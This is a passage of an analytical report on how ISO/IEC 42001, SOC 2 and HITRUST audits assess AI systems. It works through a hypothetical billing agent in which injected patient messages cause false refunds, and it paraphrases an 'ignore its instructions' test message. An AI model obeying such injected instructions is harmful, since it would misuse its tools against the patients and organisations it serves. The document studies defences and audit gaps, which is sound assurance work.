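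The auditor checks that the criteria existed beforehand, that the vendor followed its own method, that the head of product had the authority to decide, and that the monitoring takes place. If so, the vendor conforms to the standard on this point, even though the agent still pays out on 3 per cent of attacks. If nobody had recorded the decision, the auditor could have raised a nonconformity for the same agent. A competitor with a more secure agent but poor records could fail the audit.

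The vendor cannot accept every risk. If its AI policy promises that the agent will never make an unauthorised payment, the decision to accept this risk contradicts the policy, and the auditor should object. An auditor who knows AI well might also question the estimate of 500 attempts. An attacker who automated the messages could send 10,000, which would raise the expected loss to $30,000, more than the head of product has the authority to accept. But the vendor makes the estimate, and the standard sets no limit on the share of attacks that may succeed.

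The hospital can conclude from an accredited certificate that a competent outsider found a working system for managing AI within the stated scope. Somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks, and the company has a consistent method for assessing them and a procedure for dealing with failures. The certificate does not show which controls the vendor chose, which risks it accepted or how the agent performs under attack. The hospital could find the controls in the statement of applicability. To learn about the accepted risks and the agent's performance, it would have to ask for the vendor's decisions on prompt injection and the test results behind them.

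### Certificates held by AI companies

Cloud and software companies usually name the products their certificates cover, as AWS did with its original four. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names the Salesforce AI Platform, Slack AI and Agentforce, the company's product for building agents. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and describes the certificate as covering risks in their development, deployment and operation.

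Microsoft has also announced certification for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI models. The certificate covers Microsoft's management of the service, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI trained those models, and it does not cover what customers build. A customer that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its own use of Microsoft 365 Copilot can use Microsoft's certificate as part of the evidence, but an assessor must also examine the customer's own processes and set-up.

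Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been less specific in public. In January 2025 it announced that Schellman had issued it an accredited certificate for "our AI management system" (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement mentions policies for the design, development and deployment of AI but names no products, and it refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and links to a separate page for users of the consumer versions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certificate without a scope.

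OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table that clearly shows which of eight business products are in scope for three frameworks: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Six products are in scope for all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-service and internal agents, are each in scope for only two. The table has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may hold a certificate, but customers cannot tell from the table which products it would cover.

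AI developers also train models that they have not released, and their staff may use these models for months before customers do. An attacker could steal such a model or tamper with its training without touching any product on sale. None of these public descriptions mentions the training of unreleased models or their use inside the company. The word "development" in Microsoft's and Anthropic's descriptions might include some training, but a buyer should not assume so. The standard would allow a developer to include both activities, since each organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. A buyer who cares about these activities should check the scope statement on the full certificate.

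### Standing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extensive duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of areas where AI can be high-risk. A billing agent that only issued refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants could. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Act gives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate no special legal weight as evidence that a provider meets this requirement.

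Under the Act, only harmonised standards carry that weight. CEN, CENELEC or ETSI develops these European standards at the European Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the provider does not comply.

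European bodies can adopt international standards, and the Commission prefers to build on them where possible. In this case it asked for a new standard, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the quality management system in the Act. In the 2025 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC defined "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company has much more freedom to set its own objectives and decide which risks are acceptable. If the vendor's 3 per cent weakness were in a high-risk system, a properly recorded decision to accept it would not be enough, because the system would still have to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

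The European standard on quality management systems, EN 18286, was late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) prematurely said in July that the standard gave a presumption of conformity, almost three months before the citation took effect.

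EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the Act. The other standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity, were still in development in October 2026. A provider that follows EN 18286 can claim the presumption for its quality management system, but has to show in some other way that its product is secure. The high-risk rules were postponed, and now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

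Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of their existing work for EN 18286, because the draft of EN 18286 included an annex that matched the clauses of the two standards. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as preparation for the Act but warns that it will "never be your legal shield".

### The argument over certifying process

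Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that a company's way of managing risk lasts longer than any list of threats. Oracle, which helped develop the standard and holds a certificate, wants a repeatable management system instead of "ad hoc checklists", so that governance can keep pace with changes in technology and risk. ISACA also values a method that a company can apply to any model or supplier.

The argument is strongest when a new kind of attack appears between revisions of a fixed catalogue. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, and act on failures it discovers. An auditor can check this by taking a recent attack and asking when the vendor heard of it, who assessed it and what changed as a result.

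HITRUST objects that good governance is not evidence of security. Two certified companies may protect their AI systems very differently. HITRUST adds that auditors work from samples and may never test some of the listed controls, even at a certified company. It also complains that buyers cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

HITRUST sells a rival certificate, and its comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 favours its own product. It describes its certification as proof that AI systems are secure, although a vendor can pass without fully implementing every requirement. Still, its main criticisms of the standard are consistent with Sigman's account of the audit and with how the statement of applicability works. HITRUST advises most organisations to treat the two certificates as complementary. The higher level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI also combines the two approaches,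 building on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Supporters are right that a fixed list cannot anticipate every attack, but a company can follow a sound process and still make poor decisions. The vendor in the example could reassess its prompt-injection risk every six months, underestimate the number of attempts each time, and keep its certificate as long as no auditor challenged the estimate. For a hospital about to sign a three-year contract, the certificate is useful evidence that the vendor will notice new threats and deal with them in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that the agent can resist attacks already in use when the contract starts.

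## SOC 2 and the difference between a control that exists and one that works

A SOC 2 report lists the safeguards that the billing agent's vendor has chosen, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. The fuller of the two types of SOC 2 report also describes how an accountant tested each safeguard and the results. Vendors rarely publish these reports, so the hospital will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read one.

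Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, and it must follow standards from the AICPA, the accountants' institute that owns the scheme. In the Journal of Accountancy podcast interview *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki says the report gives a level of assurance on a par with an audit of financial statements. That assurance covers only what the accountant examined, much of which the vendor chooses.

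### What the report contains

The vendor writes the system description, which explains what the billing agent does, which software, staff and data it depends on, what the vendor has promised its customers, and which controls support those promises. It also lists what customers must do themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. A vendor that rents its model may leave the supplier's own controls out of the examination, but the accountant still checks how the vendor oversees the supplier.

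The vendor's managers sign a short statement, called management's assertion, vouching for the description and the controls. The accountant checks whether that statement is accurate.

The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to Pawlicki, an examination can cover any combination of these. *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), from the audit firm Tevora, treats security as the foundation and the other four as additions that depend on the service. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, so if the billing agent's vendor chose only security, it could get a clean report without anyone checking that refunds go out in the right amounts.

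Each criterion describes a result, and the vendor picks the controls that should produce it. For example, one of the 33 security criteria requires measures against threats from outside the system. The AICPA lists "points of focus" to consider under each criterion. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a vendor's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criterion.

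Finally, the accountant gives an opinion, which is "clean" if they have no material objection and "qualified" if they object to some part. A clean opinion can still come with exceptions. If staff closed one of 25 sampled accounts two days late, the accountant would record the lapse but might still decide that the vendor had met the criterion. The hospital would find the lapse in the list of test results, which many buyers never read.

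### Type 1 and Type 2

In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether, as of a single date, the description is accurate and the vendor's controls are suitably designed. Controls are suitably designed if they would, when working as described, give reasonable assurance that the vendor keeps its commitments to customers. A vendor that switched on its refund cap on Monday could include it in a Type 1 report dated Friday.

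A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. If the vendor had switched the cap off every weekend, a Type 1 report dated on a Friday could still be clean, but the tests for a Type 2 report should uncover the problem.

Neither type covers what happens afterwards. If the hospital signs a contract in November based on a report for the year to 30 June, no accountant has checked the four months in between, when the vendor may have changed the agent's model.

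### How the auditor tests a control

Auditors have four basic procedures. To test the vendor's quarterly review of the agent's permissions, an auditor can ask the manager in charge how the review works (inquiry), read the signed record of a past review (inspection), or watch staff carry one out (observation). The auditor can also repeat the review independently, comparing the agent's permissions with the tasks it has to do, and check whether the result is the same (re-performance).

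The procedures differ a good deal in strength. Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control operated, because the manager may be mistaken or may describe what ought to happen. Inspection would show that somebody signed the review every quarter, even if the reviewers never noticed that the agent could change patients' bank details, which it has no reason to do. Only re-performance would be likely to expose that mistake.

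For controls that operate many times, auditors usually take a sample. They first need a complete list to sample from, called the population. For example, before auditors sample an application's AI tools and plugins, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has them compare the vendor's inventory with product documentation, developer resources and architecture diagrams. If the vendor left a refund tool off its inventory, no sample from that inventory could include it.

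Even with a complete list, a sample can miss a lapse, just as the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could miss the skipped security reviews. Software can sometimes remove this uncertainty, because a program can search a whole year's logs as easily as a few days' logs. The auditor must then check that the logs are complete and unaltered.

For an automated safeguard, an auditor may also test one instance and then check that nobody changed the settings during the audit period. This works well if the software treats every case alike, but less well if it has to recognise attacks, because an attacker can word the next message differently.

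The AICPA is revising its attestation standards, which govern how accountants conduct SOC 2 examinations. In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the compliance firm Bright Defense suggests the changes could lead auditors to pay more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable. Better evidence would make lapses harder to overlook, but it would not settle what that evidence shows.

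### Four claims about one control

Suppose the vendor has a filter that screens patients' messages for prompt injection before the agent reads them. "The filter works" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has documented the filter | A policy or design document | Control presence |
| The filter is in place | The live settings, or a test message that the filter blocks | Control presence |
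| The filter ran as described throughout the period | Logs from sampled days, records of outages and changes | Operating effectiveness |
| The filter reduces successful attacks | Success rates of attacks with the filter on and off | Control effectiveness |

A Type 1 report can support the claims that the filter is documented and in place. A Type 2 report can also support the claim that the filter ran as described, which is all "operating effectiveness" means in an audit report. A buyer could easily take the term to mean that the filter stops attacks.

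The opinion on design comes somewhat closer to addressing control effectiveness, because the accountant must judge whether the controls would achieve their purpose if they ran. An accountant who learned that a filter missed most attacks, and that no other control could stop a patient's message from triggering a payment, ought to object. But the accountant usually judges design from documents and explanations, and may have no reason to suspect a problem unless somebody has measured the filter's success rate.

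### A hypothetical filter with a clean report

In this invented example, the vendor's system description lists a control under which the filter screens every incoming message and engineers receive an alert if it stops running. The accountant is preparing a Type 2 report for the year to 30 June.

The accountant reads the filter's settings, picks 25 days at random, and confirms from the logs that the filter ran on all of them. The accountant also tells the agent in a test message to ignore its instructions and refund a different account, and the filter blocks the message. The accountant writes "No exceptions noted" beside this control and issues a clean opinion.

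A security researcher then sends 200 varied injection messages through the same filter, some in other languages and some inside images. The filter stops 140 of them. The accountant's finding is still correct, because the filter ran every day as described, but the accountant's one test message happened to use a phrase that almost any filter would catch.

The harm from the other 30 per cent depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the agent obeys one in ten of the injected messages that reach it, whether or not the filter is on. Of 500 attempts in a year, 150 would get past the filter and 15 would produce a false refund, compared with 50 false refunds without the filter. So the filter is worth having, and with refunds capped at $100, the remaining loss would be at most $1,500 a year. The head of product accepted this same risk in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, but the hospital would not learn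 about it from either the certificate or the SOC 2 report.

An extra criterion requiring the filter to stop at least 95 per cent of an agreed set of attacks could have revealed the weakness. The accountant would then have needed test results, and a stop rate of 70 per cent would have been an exception. The criterion should also limit how many genuine messages the filter may block, since a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the agent useless.

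The report's conclusion depends on exactly how the vendor words the control. Suppose the vendor instead promises to test the filter every month and investigate any result below 95 per cent. If the filter scores 70 per cent every month and the vendor opens an investigation each time, the control has operated as described and the report may again be clean. The hospital would have to ask for the test results to see the low scores. It could also ask for an independent attack test like the researcher's, which measures the filter directly, however the vendor worded its controls.

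### Encryption and other controls that are easier to trust

Some controls nearly always work if they are in place. Suppose the vendor uses a well-established algorithm to encrypt the disks that hold patients' records. The accountant confirms that encryption is on, that the vendor stores the keys elsewhere, and that only two employees can reach them. A thief who stole a disk would then almost certainly be unable to read anything on it.

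The accountant did not test the algorithm and did not need to, because cryptographers have tried to break the common algorithms in public for many years. Unless someone finds a serious weakness, a company that uses one of them only has to get the settings and keys right, and an auditor can inspect those. The vendor's filter has not had years of public testing. It may be unique to the vendor, and what it catches depends on how the attacker writes.

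Encryption protects only against particular threats. The billing agent must read the decrypted records to do its job, so disk encryption doesn't stop an injected message from making it reveal them. The refund cap resembles encryption in that software either enforces the limit or doesn't, whatever the message contains, and an auditor can confirm it by attempting a refund above the limit. A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence for the cap than for the filter, even if the accountant reports the same result for both.

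### What accountants promise

Accountants can fairly reply that Type 2 reports aren't designed to measure resistance to attack. An audit of financial statements doesn't guarantee future profits, and few investors blame the auditor for that. SOC 2 also has to suit very different companies, such as payroll processors and cloud hosts. Many of its criteria cover things like staff training or recovery from outages, for which an attack success rate would make no sense.

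Evidence that a control ran all year is also valuable. Suppose a filter does well in an attack test in February, but in March an engineer switches it off to fix a fault and forgets to switch it back on. The agent then runs without a filter, and a Type 2 examination has a reasonable chance of finding this. A buyer might well be better off with a weaker filter that always runs than with a strong one that nobody maintains.

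The reply holds for the accountant, who reported accurately on what the standards require, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people in the market talk about these reports. Pawlicki describes SOC 2 as reassurance that a provider's controls are "operating effectively to protect their client's information". An accountant would read that as a careful statement about controls and criteria, but a hospital's purchasing manager would probably take it to mean that the information is safe. Pawlicki also warns about boilerplate reports from accountants who did no real examination, but the filter's weakness would go unnoticed even in an honest report.

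### No AI requirements in the criteria

The current Trust Services Criteria date from 2017 and contain no requirements specific to AI. In 2022, the AICPA updated the points of focus and the guidance on system descriptions but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). Tevora confirmed in August 2026 that these were still the current texts.

An accountant can apply the trust services criteria to an AI agent without first showing that they are suitable. According to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a body that the institute's council has designated, and the committee that wrote these criteria consulted the public before adopting them.

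The general criteria can still cover AI. A vendor has to assess its risks, control changes to its systems and watch for unusual activity, and an accountant may ask how it does this for the agent. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a training session for companies, lists the system description, risk assessment, AI governance and model monitoring among the areas where a provider's use of AI may matter. Baker Tilly fits AI risks into the five parts of COSO, the general framework for internal control on which the AICPA based its criteria. These approaches are sensible, but each firm has worked out its own. Writing for the accounting firm MGO in *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation*, Wisnieski (2026) stresses that SOC 2 is a risk-based examination, not a checklist. This allows a good accountant to follow up a risk that the criteria do not mention,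 but does not require any accountant to do so.

Two vendors of billing agents could therefore both have clean Type 2 reports on security after different tests. The first vendor lists an injection filter, a monthly attack test, limits on the agent's tools and a security review before each change of model, and its accountant tests all four. The second describes its agent in two sentences and lists staff logins, backups, code review and disk encryption, so its accountant tests those instead. A hospital that compared only the accountants' opinions would see no difference, although nobody had checked any defence against prompt injection in the second agent.

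The AICPA has started to address this. In October 2026 it published draft criteria with points of focus on AI subjects including prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, governance and training data management (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier. A twelve-month examination period starting that day would end in late December 2028, so the hospital might not see a report under the new criteria until 2029. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

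The draft would make it harder for an accountant to overlook prompt injection. But the AI material is in the points of focus, and unless their status changes, vendors will not have to address every one. The second vendor's accountant would at least have a reason to ask why the vendor had no defence against manipulated prompts. Whether a filter that stops 70 per cent of attacks is good enough would probably still be a matter of judgement.

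Two other AICPA projects from October 2026 have similar names but different purposes. One is a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements, which does not deal with SOC 2 (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The other, a joint offering with AIUC, is closer to the hospital's problem. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It adds AI requirements for vendors that choose it but does not change an ordinary SOC 2 report.

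### What an auditor of an AI application might inspect

The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for its AI Controls Matrix describe more concretely what an examination of the agent could include. The version for application providers suits a vendor that builds a product on someone else's model. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report may borrow from the guidelines but is not required to.

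The steps range from reading documents to studying the results of attacks. The table lists each step with the strongest claim it could reasonably support.

| Subject | What the auditor does | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Checks that the documentation is clear and comprehensive | The control is documented |
| Agent boundaries | Requests a list of the agent's roles, tools and authorised actions | The control is documented |
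| Agent boundaries | Verifies that technical measures keep the agent within its limits | The control is in place |
| Source code | Examines a sample of code reviews, tickets and scan logs | The control ran as described, if the sample spans the period |
| Input validation | Confirms that red teams attack the application periodically | The testing ran as described |
| Sandboxing | Reviews penetration tests and attempts to gain extra privileges | The control reduces successful attacks, if the results are good and still apply |

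The row on red teams is easy to misread. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. If the auditor confirms only that the attacks took place, this is evidence that the vendor runs its testing programme, but the filter might have failed every test. The Cloud Security Alliance also has the auditor read the red team's reports and check that the vendor made improvements. An auditor who does this carefully will learn a lot about the filter, but how much the hospital learns depends on what the auditor puts in the report.

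Some steps could support different claims depending on how the auditor carries them out. One is to verify the vendor's filters "against AI-specific threats", including logic attacks and messages in several languages. An auditor could compare the filter's settings with a list of threats, which would show that the vendor had thought about them, or send the filter a few hundred attacks, which would produce a figure like the 70 per cent in the example. Another step is to verify that the vendor monitors its filter effectively, but the guidelines don't set a success rate that the filter has to reach.

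The guidelines also suggest that vendors track how many prompts the application rejects. This number alone doesn't measure how well the filter works. If the billing agent's filter rejects 350 messages a year, there may have been 350 attacks, all of them caught, or 500 attacks, of which 150 were missed. The vendor can't tell which from its logs, because the filter doesn't flag the attacks it misses. To find out, someone has to send a known number of attacks and count how many get through.

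A similar difficulty affects the control on prompt differentiation, which should enable the model to distinguish the vendor's instructions from text that a user supplies. The auditor can easily confirm that markers surround the user's text and that the application stores its own instructions separately. But a language model may still follow an instruction inside text that the vendor has correctly marked as a patient's message. These checks therefore show only that the control is in place. Somebody would again have to attack the agent to find out whether the control protects it.

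Under the guidelines, an auditor checks whether a vendor's SOC 2 or other assurance report, if it has one, included AI-specific risks in its scope. The hospital can check the report it has in the same way, by searching the system description for the agent and the list of tests for any control against prompt injection. If it finds a filter there, it should next request the results of the vendor's latest attack test, including the number of attempts and the version of the agent tested.

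## How maturity scores turn controls into a pass or a fail

An accountant who finds a lapse during a SOC 2 examination has to judge whether it is serious enough to qualify the opinion. HITRUST instead passes a vendor if its average score across the requirements reaches a fixed threshold. An outside assessor scores each requirement using a maturity model, a scale that grades how far a practice has developed, from having a written policy to measuring how the practice operates and correcting it.

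Maturity models come from software development. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge the contractors who wrote its software, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed what became the Capability Maturity Model. Its five levels ranged from organisations whose projects succeeded only if the people on them happened to be good, to organisations that used measurements of their own work to keep improving. NIST later applied the idea to information security in a review method called PRISMA. HITRUST (2020) lists PRISMA's levels as policies, procedures, implementation, testing and integration. HITRUST kept the first three and changed the last two to "measured" and "managed".

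HITRUST also changed how the levels combine. Under the Capability Maturity Model, an organisation had to satisfy everything at one level before it could claim the next. HITRUST scores the levels separately for each requirement and adds up the results, so a vendor can earn marks for running a filter even if none of its policies cover it.

### Five levels and their weights

The table applies the levels to the billing agent's filter against prompt injection.

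| Level | Weight | What earns full marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15 | A written rule that covers the whole requirement | A document says staff must filter patients' messages |
| Procedure | 20 | Instructions that a qualified person could follow | Steps for setting up and updating the filter |
| Implemented | 40 | The control is in place throughout the scope | The filter runs on every channel that reaches the agent |
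| Measured | 10 | Independent staff track the control against a target | Monthly attack tests, with a target of 95 per cent stopped |
| Managed | 15 | A documented process deals with every problem found | Managers decide what to do about each missed target |

HITRUST introduced these weights for assessments created from the end of 2019, raising those for "implemented" and "managed" and lowering the other three. "Implemented" now counts for at least twice as much as any other level. HITRUST's reason was that mature organisations prioritise putting controls in place and operating them. "Measured" counts for the least, although it comes closest to checking whether a control works.

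Under the scoring rubric in HITRUST (2023), the assessor judges coverage and strength at each level. Coverage is the share of the requirement's numbered parts that the vendor meets. The measure of strength depends on the level. For a policy, it is whether the policy is written down, and for implementation, it is the share of systems and sites that apply the control. Together, coverage and strength give one of five ratings, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the level's marks. At full strength, coverage of at least 90 per cent earns all the marks, 66 to 89 per cent earns three-quarters, and 33 to 65 per cent earns half.

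The data-poisoning requirement has four parts: checking the original training data, checking the data used to adapt the model, checking the data the system retrieves while answering, and removing anything suspicious. A vendor that did everything except check the retrieved data would get 75 per cent for implementation. For an agent that looks up patients' records all day, the missing check could easily be the most important part.

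In the same way, the score can hide the complete absence of a control at one site. HITRUST's handbook for assessors gives the example of fire extinguishers and smoke detectors in an office and two data centres. The office has neither, one data centre has only extinguishers, and the other has both. Two of the three sites apply the control, average coverage is 50 per cent, and the assessor awards half marks.

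At the "measured" level, the marks depend on who measures the filter and whether the measurement is what HITRUST calls a metric, meaning one that the vendor tracks over time against a stated threshold or target. If the filter's own team measures it, the vendor can get at most 25 per cent without a metric and 75 per cent with one. If independent staff measure it, the vendor can get at most 50 per cent without a metric and full marks with one.

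Suppose an independent team attacks the filter every month. The target is to stop 95 per cent of attacks, but the filter stops only 70 per cent each time. The vendor has an independent metric, so it can get full marks for "measured". It can also get full marks for "managed" if it puts every missed target through a documented process that weighs cost and risk. HITRUST counts accepting a risk as one way of treating it, so managers could leave the filter as it is. A filter that misses 30 per cent of attacks could then score 100 out of 100. The vendor would still know about the weakness and have the test results that the hospital needs.

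The assessor needs evidence that a control has been running for some time. A new control must operate for 90 days before the assessor can test it, and a new policy must have been in force for 60 days. For a manual control that staff perform daily, the assessor samples at least 25 days. For an automated control, one test is enough if the assessor also checks the settings. A prompt filter is automated, so its implementation score might depend on its settings and one blocked message, much like the accountant's test in the SOC 2 example.

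### The two AI certificates

HITRUST offers two versions of its AI security certificate. The vendor's general security assessment determines which one it can get.

| | ai1 | ai2 |
|---|---|---|
| General assessment | e1 or i1 | r2 |
| Levels scored | Implemented | Policy, procedure and implemented; measured and managed are optional |
| Average needed | 83 | 62 |
| Valid for | One year | Two years, with an interim assessment after the first |
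| Leaving out a supplier's controls | Allowed | Not allowed |

The last row matters when a vendor rents its model from a supplier. In an ai1 assessment, the vendor may exclude the controls that the supplier operates, and the assessor marks those requirements "not applicable". In an ai2 assessment, somebody has to test those controls, or the vendor has to rely on an assessment of the supplier. A hospital that receives an ai1 certificate from a vendor should therefore check whether it excludes the supplier's controls.

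A vendor that fails the general assessment does not get the AI certificate either, however well it scored on the AI requirements. It gets only a "validated" report, which records its scores and the fact that they did not meet the certification threshold. A vendor that passes the general assessment but fails the AI one still gets the general certificate. HITRUST (2024) explains that nobody can give reliable assurance about AI security without also checking the ordinary IT that the AI runs on. This is sensible, since an attacker who steals an administrator's password does not need to fool the model.

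HITRUST certifies deployed systems but not AI development. In its words, it does not certify "built but not installed" software. Companies that supply datasets or test models for others cannot get that work certified either. A company that develops a model can get certification for the service through which customers use it. Some requirements would then cover its training data, but the certificate would be for the running service. A model the company had trained but not yet deployed could not be certified, even if it was the company's most valuable target for thieves.

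An AI system may also change while its certificate is valid. The vendor must tell HITRUST about significant changes to the certified environment, and the handbook now lists a change of AI model as a possible example.

### Seven missing controls and a pass

The ai1 scores only implementation and weights all the AI requirements equally. Suppose all 44 apply to the billing agent, and its vendor has fully implemented 37 and none of the other seven. The average is 37 × 100 ÷ 44, or 84.1, which is above the threshold of 83. If eight were missing, the average would be 81.8 and the vendor would fail.

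The seven could be any of the 44, because no single AI requirement has a minimum score. They might be input filtering, output filtering, limits on what the model can access, limits on how fast users can send requests, monitoring of inputs and outputs, a way for people to intervene, and attack testing. An agent with none of these would have little protection against a patient's message that told it to refund the wrong account. The general e1 or i1 assessment also has to reach 83 in each subject area, but HITRUST leaves the AI requirements out of those averages.

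However, the vendor would have to promise to fix some or all of the seven. According to the handbook, the ai1 uses the same logic for corrective action plans as the e1 and i1. A requirement needs a plan if it scores below 100 and its group of related requirements averages below 80. If the group averages 80 or more, the shortfall is only a "gap", which needs no plan. A missing control would therefore avoid a plan only if its group had at least four fully implemented controls, since four scores of 100 and one of zero average 80. Most of the seven would probably need a plan.

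A plan sets out the action, the person responsible, the completion date and the current status. One of the sample plans in HITRUST's handbook is for a company that scored zero on both procedure and implementation for checking the data in online transactions. The company promises to write the procedure and start keeping a log by the end of the year, and the status is "Not Started". The assessor reviews each plan for clarity and considers whether the vendor can show progress, but the vendor can get its certificate before it has fixed anything.

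For an ai2, the interim assessment after a year covers the corrective action plans. The ai1 has no interim assessment, so the agent could run without an input filter until the certificate expired. The vendor could not accept the risk instead, because HITRUST allows that only for requirements that score at least 62. But for a hospital about to start using the agent, a plan with a distant completion date would have much the same effect as accepting the risk.

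The vendor can send buyers only a certification letter. The hospital should ask for the full report and read the corrective action plans, since a plan to install a filter means the agent does not yet have a complete one.

### Passing the ai2 without measuring anything

A vendor that scores nothing for "measured" also scores nothing for "managed", because the rubric for "managed" requires measurements as the starting point. It can still earn 15 for policy, 20 for procedure and 40 for implementation, a total of 75. The ai2 threshold is 62, so a system can pass even if nobody at the vendor has measured whether its controls work.

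A vendor that leaves out the optional levels needs almost the same share of the available marks for the ai2 as for the ai1, although the ai2 threshold is lower. The ai2 requires 62 of the 75 marks available to this vendor, or 82.7 per cent, and the ai1 requires 83 per cent. If the vendor had full marks on 37 requirements and zero on seven, as in the previous example, its average would be 63.1, and it would pass the AI threshold again.

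The next table shows other combinations. For simplicity, each vendor gets the same score on every requirement. Columns two to six show the percentage of each level's marks.

| Vendor | Policy | Procedure | Implemented | Measured | Managed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full paperwork, controls three-quarters in place | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| B: half the paperwork, controls fully in place | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 57.5 |
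| C: nothing in writing, controls fully in place | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 48.75 |
| D: full paperwork and measurement, controls half in place | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Vendors A and D pass, and B and C fail, although B and C have all their controls in place. HITRUST has a reasonable argument for giving marks to paperwork, because if only one employee knows how to update the filter, the updates may stop when that person leaves. But a patient whose account the agent wrongly charges this month would have been better off with vendor B.

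Vendor D has the highest total but the fewest controls. On paper, it measures everything and follows up every problem, and the points it earns for this make up for the controls it lacks. HITRUST's reviewers might well question this result, but the scoring rules permit it. The only cap linking the last two levels prevents the "managed" score from exceeding the coverage of the vendor's measurements.

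The ai2 has one safeguard that the ai1 lacks. Each subject area in the r2 assessment must average at least 62, and HITRUST includes the AI requirements in the r2 averages. A vendor that neglected all its AI controls in one area would therefore need good scores on that area's ordinary controls to reach 62.

The r2 also has its own rules for corrective action. A requirement needs a plan if it scores below 71, is not fully implemented, and belongs to a group that HITRUST requires for certification and that also averages below 71. Vendor A, with 65 on everything, would need many plans. But because 65 is above 62, it could do a risk analysis and accept the risks instead.

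### Treating ratings as numbers

Averaging scores makes sense only if the differences between them mean something. HITRUST's five ratings are ordinal, so they rank controls without establishing how far apart they are. Nobody has shown that moving a control up from "partially compliant" to "mostly compliant" reduces risk as much as moving one down from "partially compliant" to "somewhat compliant" increases it.

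HITRUST describes its scoring as "quasi-quantitative" and calls the percentages "rough" equivalents of the ratings. In 2019 it replaced words such as "none, some, and all" in the rubric with number ranges. This helps assessors choose the same rating, but it does not make the distances between ratings equal.

The weights are also a matter of judgement, and they can decide who passes. Suppose HITRUST moved 15 points from paperwork to implementation, so that policy and procedure were each worth 10 and implementation was worth 55. Vendor A's total would fall from 65 to 61.25 and Vendor B's would rise from 57.5 to 65, so A would now fail and B would pass, even though neither had changed anything. HITRUST moved its weights in this direction in 2019, but the arithmetic can't show whether it moved them the right distance.

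Small differences in compliance can also change the result. HITRUST's *Requirement Scoring Calculator* rates 89.99 per cent as "mostly compliant", worth 75, and 90 per cent as "fully compliant", worth 100. A vendor just below 90 per cent on every requirement would average 75 and fail the ai1, while one at 90 per cent would average 100. The vendor that was missing seven controls altogether would pass with 84.1, though it may well be easier to attack than the vendor that failed, because an attacker can exploit the missing filter however good the encryption is.

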